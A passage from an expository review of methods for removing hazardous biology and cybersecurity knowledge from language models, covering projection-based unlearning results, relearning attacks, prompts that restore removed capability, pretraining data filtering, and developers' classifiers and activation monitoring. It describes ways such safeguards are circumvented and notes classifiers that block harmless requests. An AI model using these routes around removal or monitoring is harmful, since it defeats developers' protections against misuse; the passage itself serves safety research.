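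Ronchetti tries to build that boundary into the mathematics. His method records a layer's activity on harmless questions from the same field as the dangerous ones, such as questions about checking a security patch. It finds the main directions of that activity and allows only changes to the weights that have no effect along them. If $\Delta W$ is a proposed change, $h$ is the layer's input and the columns of $V$ are the protected directions, the change affects the layer's output by

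$$\Delta W\,(I - VV^{\top})\,h$$

The change has no effect on an input that lies entirely along the protected directions. For example, if the first axis is the only protected direction, the change has no effect on an input of (5, 0) and acts only on the 2 in an input of (5, 2).

The approach would fail if harmless questions used nearly every direction, because too few would be left for unlearning. In the layers that Ronchetti changed, 8 percent of the directions held 95 percent of the activity on harmless questions. With a stricter target of 99 percent and larger sets of questions, between 27 and 73 percent of the directions were still free.

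The results on four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters were mixed. One version of the method reduced the share of hazardous requests that Qwen3.5-4B complied with from 22.5 to 3.9 percent, but for Gemma-3-4B the share fell only from 30.6 to 23.3 percent. Both models still answered all the matched harmless questions correctly.

Another version, which edits the weights in a single step, cut accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 41.1 to 39.1 percent in Gemma and from 38.4 to 31.5 percent in Granite. Guessing would score 25 percent, so Gemma lost about an eighth of its advantage over guessing and Granite about half. Accuracy on the matched harmless questions stayed at 99.6 percent or above.

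Both versions resisted recovery over 100 steps of retraining, while ordinary unlearning lost half its effect within 30. That is encouraging, but this test was shorter than the Korean relearning test, which ran for 500 steps. The mathematical guarantee covers only activity like that on the sampled harmless questions, so it does not protect legitimate uses that nobody thought to include. The experiments show that a model can keep closely related harmless skills during unlearning, but they do not yet show that it can do so while losing most of a dangerous skill.

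### Information supplied in the prompt

A user can supply in the prompt the knowledge that a developer has removed from the model. Shilov and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who argue that this makes every method of removing knowledge vulnerable.

Supplying removed knowledge in the prompt is a bigger problem for narrow capabilities than for languages. Small models translated Kalamang poorly even with a grammar book in the prompt. But one document might be enough to fill a gap in a model's scientific knowledge, and the model would still have the general scientific skill to use it.

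How much this weakens the case for removal depends on the user. Removal still keeps the model from helping people who don't know what to look for, and they would gain more from that help than people who already have the information and understand it. This protection is weaker if the model can search the web, because it could then find some of the missing information itself.

Ronchetti also tested prompts that began with an example of legitimate scientific work. One such example raised compliance with hazardous requests from 17.9 to 37.4 percent in the original Qwen model, and from 1.5 to 15.8 percent after unlearning. The example was harmless, so it probably didn't supply the missing knowledge. The model must still have had some of the ability, and the example made it more willing or better able to use it.

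Shilov and colleagues reply that removal should be one safeguard among several, and Barez and colleagues reach the same conclusion about unlearning. This reply is convincing when the safeguards have different weaknesses. For instance, a user who pastes hazardous information into a prompt gets around the removal, but a classifier that reads prompts could detect that information. The reply is much less convincing if the developer has published the weights, because the user can then run the model without any classifier.

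### What developers say about their own models

Developers have reported experiments with removing dangerous knowledge, but their descriptions of released models emphasize other safeguards much more. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, August 2025) describes the most detailed experiment, which was done at Anthropic. The researchers used a classifier to find documents with harmful information about weapons, then trained models from scratch with and without those documents.

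At a medium model size, filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would score 25. This removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. But the unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above guessing, so it had little hazardous knowledge to lose. The result is therefore weak evidence about how filtering would affect a model with extensive hazardous knowledge.

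The experiment also showed how hard it is to label such text. Classifying text by language poses no comparable difficulty. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they had Claude write harmful and harmless examples for testing their classifiers. The classifier that did best on those examples needed too much compute to run on all the training text, so they used it to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. Models trained with this two-step filter did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differed from the artificial ones, and that harm may be too nuanced to define in a prompt.

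The post doesn't say whether Anthropic filters the training text of its released models this way. In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues wrote that leading developers were increasingly filtering their training data, citing OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among others. The companies' descriptions from 2026 are less specific. Anthropic's September system card mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", without saying what the classification is for. Its training summary for Claude Opus 5 describes only filtering for illegal content. In July, OpenAI described filters for personal information and for harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual content involving minors. Its account of GPT-5.6's training data doesn't mention biology or cybersecurity.

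Whatever these companies filter out, they rely on other measures to keep dangerous abilities from the public. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable, which anyone can use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offers Mythos directly only to vetted people and organisations. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 to behave safely, monitors the internal activity of its two more capable versions for signs of an unsafe answer, and scans some conversations as they happen. It also reserves the most sensitive abilities for trusted defenders.

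Outside tests confirm that the knowledge is still in the model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of the largest GPT-5.6 model with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. On three of the four benchmarks of biological knowledge, the model scored higher than any the testers had assessed before.

These safeguards also interfere with harmless uses. Anthropic acknowledges that its cybersecurity classifiers block some harmless requests. OpenAI's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, and users can retry affected legitimate requests on a less capable model. But a company can adjust a classifier after release, as Anthropic did to reduce false alarms, whereas a model trained without virology needs further training to learn it.

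External safeguards work only while the developer controls the model, so removal matters most for open-weight models. Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the dangerous modules before releasing such a model. They have not yet tested how well the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.
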